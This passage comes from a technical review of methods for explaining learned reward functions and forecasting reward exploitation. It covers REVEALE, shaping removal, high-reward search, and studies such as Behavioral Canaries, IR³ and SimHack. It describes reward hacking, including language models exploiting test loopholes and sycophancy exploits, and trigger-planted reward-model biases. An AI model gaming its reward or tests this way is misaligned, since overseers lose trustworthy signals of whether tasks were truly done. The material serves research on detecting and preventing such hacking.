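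An agent can behave poorly without exploiting its learned reward. In a running task called HalfCheetah, the reward learned from the most data gave 816 to an expert and only 191 to the policy trained on it. The reward ranked the two correctly, but the training algorithm had failed to find the better behaviour. An analyst who predicted from this reward that the agent would run well would have been wrong, and no explanation of the reward could have shown why.

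Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons as the policy changed, the defence that had worked for Christiano and colleagues. After 50 rounds, the reaching policy still performed poorly.

### Correcting a reward through its explanations

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, presents REVEALE, the most direct attempt to use local explanations against unseen faults. The method starts with many candidate rewards that all fit the same ranked trajectories. In the paper's example of the driver who stops for a person with dogs, one candidate ignores dogs, a second rewards stopping only when a person and dogs are together, a third rewards stopping for either, as the developers intend, and a fourth rewards stopping for anything, including leaves.

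The method alternates between checking and correcting:

1. The algorithm picks the most probable reward, given the rankings.
2. A tester chooses states from the training data, and the algorithm explains the reward at each one by showing its value and a weight for every feature.
3. If the tester rejects an explanation, the algorithm shows the explanation that another candidate would give, and the tester picks the better of the two.
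4. The algorithm drops or marks down candidates whose explanations disagree with the tester's choices, and starts again.

In the example, if the explanation of a familiar state showed a low weight on dogs, the tester would learn that the car might not stop for a dog that is alone, even though no recording includes that case.

It can do this because the reward in the example is linear. The gradient of a weighted sum is the same everywhere, so one local explanation gives the whole formula. Mahmud and colleagues prove that a single correct gradient from the tester identifies a linear reward. Choosing between randomly generated pairs halves the set of candidates each time on average, so seven choices remove about 99% of them. They caution that real explanations may not be random in the way they assume in their proof. A saliency map that shows only the size of each gradient leaves the signs unknown,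 so with five features up to 32 rewards would fit.

The researchers tested the method in five small domains, where the training data either left out certain states or contained features that always occurred together. They used 64 choices between explanations for linear rewards and 256 for the two domains with neural-network rewards. The table gives the agents' average cost in new situations after training on each reward, so lower is better.

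| Domain | Rankings only | With gradients | With unsigned saliency maps | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water World | 6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Dog Walk | 4.19 | 2.01 | 15.6 | 2.00 |
| Lava Land | 7.72 | 2.50 | 5.50 | 2.50 |
| Route planning (network) | 6.20 | 4.41 | 4.51 | 3.58 |

In the fifth domain, Coin Rush, agents collect rewards instead of avoiding costs. They earned nothing with rankings alone and 29.1 out of a possible 29.3 with gradients. Adding trajectories did not bring similar gains, because accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for networks.

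In Lava Land, no training state contains lava, so the data don't determine its weight, and the agent may learn to walk through it. A gradient can help by measuring how the reward would change if the lava feature increased, even though no state in the data has lava. The unsigned maps did badly in Dog Walk because they could show that dogs mattered but not whether to stop for them. Agents given these maps did much worse than agents given no explanations.

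These are the best results for local explanations in any of the reward-learning studies, but they come from favourable conditions. Three of the five rewards are linear, and all have short lists of named features. Each result averages 60 runs, so the feedback evidently came from a program with access to the intended reward. The lamp reward would pass every such test, because its gradient equals the true reward's at every training state.

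### Removing the shaping first

To check the third condition, an analyst can remove shaping before explaining the reward. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* describes how to do this automatically. A second network represents the potential $\Phi$, and gradient descent adjusts it to make the shaped reward as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity is the average size of the reward, $\mathbb E\,|r'(s,a,s')|$, which is low when most steps have zero reward. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next. For the robot that earned 10 at its goal and 1 for each step towards it, removing the shaping lowers the average size over a four-step trip from 3.5 to 2.5.

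In a 10×10 gridworld, the researchers obscured simple rewards with shaping, including potentials chosen at random. The method recovered something close to the original each time. Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons were much harder to simplify. They still looked noisy afterwards in the gridworld, but became easier to read in a task of driving a car up a hill.

The method removed almost all of the deliberate shaping from the same hill task, so the noise left in the learned rewards was probably real error. An analyst can look for exploits in that noise without worrying that a strong response to distance, for example, is harmless shaping. The simplified reward is equivalent to the original for an optimal agent but may not be for a real one, so an analyst should return to the original reward when judging the fourth condition.

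### Choosing states by searching for high reward

Training states are a poor place to look for exploits because the agent won't stay there. A better choice is the set of states that a reward-maximising agent would seek out, and an analyst can look for these before training one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, search for trajectories $\tau$ that maximise

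$$\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\tau}\hat R(s,a,s')+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $\hat R$ is the current learned reward and $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under a model of how the environment works. The first term covers the second condition, because it adds up reward over the trajectory. The other term covers the first condition, with a larger $\lambda$ giving more realistic behaviour. The user labels each step of the result as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward learns from the labels. The method also looks for trajectories with the lowest reward, those on which several copies of the reward network disagree, and those least like earlier examples.

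In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The demonstrations started in the lower left corner and moved up and to the right until they reached the goal. The reward network extrapolated from this and assigned even higher reward to continuing in the same direction, so the first search for high reward went straight to the upper right corner. A simulated user labelled those positions neutral, which corrected the error before any agent acted on it. When the researchers later started agents in the upper right, those with rewards learned only from real behaviour failed 75% of the time, while those trained with the new method never entered the trap.

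This forecasts exploitation in a small way, since the search showed where an agent would go and why. But leaving out the high-reward searches did not worsen the results in this task, so the other kinds of search could apparently correct the fault too. The researchers also had to set $\lambda$ to zero, which let the search jump to positions the agent could not reach in one move. In a car racing game with images as input, only fully realistic trajectories worked well, partly because people would struggle to label the others.

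Realistic transitions also matter when comparing rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) reports that EPIC can fail for learned rewards because it evaluates them on transitions that may be impossible. The paper's new measure, which stays close to realistic transitions, predicted how well policies would perform much better than EPIC did.

A search can still miss an exploit. The method of Reddy and colleagues follows gradients, and for the lamp reward a search that starts in ordinary light would raise $p$ to 1 and stop there, since the gradient in $s$ is zero. The analyst would need to start from many random points, a tenth of which would be bright enough. A high reward also isn't enough to identify a fault. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), the responses that scored above 0.85 in a test of sycophancy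 included 32 genuine ones and 74 exploits, and the two groups had similar rewards. Someone has to judge each search result, although the reward model's internal activations clearly separated the two groups in that study.

### Local and global explanations at each step

Neither local nor global explanations include the rules of the environment, so they can't show that an agent can reach a fault in the reward. A tree helps by listing every region where it assigns a high reward, and an analyst can then look for actions that would lead to each one. Counterfactual trajectories already include the actions, but only for the behaviour that someone has searched.

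Global explanations are more useful for comparing the total rewards of different plans, provided they are accurate in the states the agent visits. With the car's eight-leaf tree, one could multiply each leaf's reward by the number of steps a plan spends there, add the results, and compare the totals for two plans. A saliency map or a ranking of features gives no totals. Local edits can supply totals if the analyst records the actual rewards and knows how long each behaviour lasts.

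Shaping distorts both kinds of explanation equally, but an analyst can test for it with a single trajectory. If an agent returns to its starting state, an undiscounted shaping term adds up to zero over the loop. The agent could collect any remaining reward again by repeating the loop.

Local explanations have a modest advantage for the fourth condition. A series of them along the route from ordinary behaviour to the exploit shows whether the reward rises gradually, which would guide the agent to the exploit, or stays flat until the last step, as it does with the lamp. A global tree surrogate returns the same reward throughout each leaf, so it can make a gradual rise look like a sudden jump. Neither local nor global explanations describe how much the agent explores or how long it trains.

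### Forecasts scored against trained policies

Recent work has begun to measure how faults in a reward carry over to a policy. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) trained reward models to prefer certain responses when a document contained a trigger. On two datasets, the trigger raised the reward for those responses by 0.48 and 0.53. After reinforcement learning, its effects on the policy were about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% to 23% as large. The paper attributes this reduction to the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. An analyst who predicted the policy's behaviour from the exact size of the reward bias would therefore have overestimated the effect several times over.

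*IR³* (2026) comes closer to explaining the exploit itself. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break a reward score into a sum of interpretable features, then scores each feature for its contribution to hacking. Because the parts add up to the reward, they show how much each feature adds to it, which most attributions of a language model's reward do not. *IR³* reports that acting on the hacking scores reduced hacking while keeping the model's other capabilities within 3% of the original. This is evidence that the method helps diagnose and repair hacking, but not that it can predict an exploit in advance, which is harder.

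In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict, before training, the step at which at least half of a language model's attempts at coding problems will exploit a loophole. The reward comes from automatic tests instead of a learned function, and the researchers already know the loopholes. For each problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, exploit the loophole, or do something else. It learns from a few real training runs how each batch of attempts changes these probabilities, then simulates runs with other settings.

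The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the results for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight new training plans. They compared the predictions with ten real runs of each plan.

| Method of forecasting | Error in the typical starting step | Rank correlation across plans |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the same plan | 23.5% | 0.67 |
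| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |

A model that exploited the loophole more often before training did not always start relying on it sooner. The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each one and the learning rate all changed the timing, even when the starting model was the same. Putting easy problems before hard ones made exploitation worse, and more attempts per problem made it start earlier. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose the order of the problems and found plans under which training ran 96.6% longer before exploitation took over.

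These forecasts show that the fourth condition is partly predictable when the exploit has already appeared in some smaller runs. None of them uses an explanation of the reward, so their accuracy doesn't show that trees or saliency maps can predict exploitation. Explanations could be tested in the same way. Before anyone trains on a reward, an analyst could use an explanation of it to predict which behaviour it will produce and how soon, then score the prediction against repeated runs.
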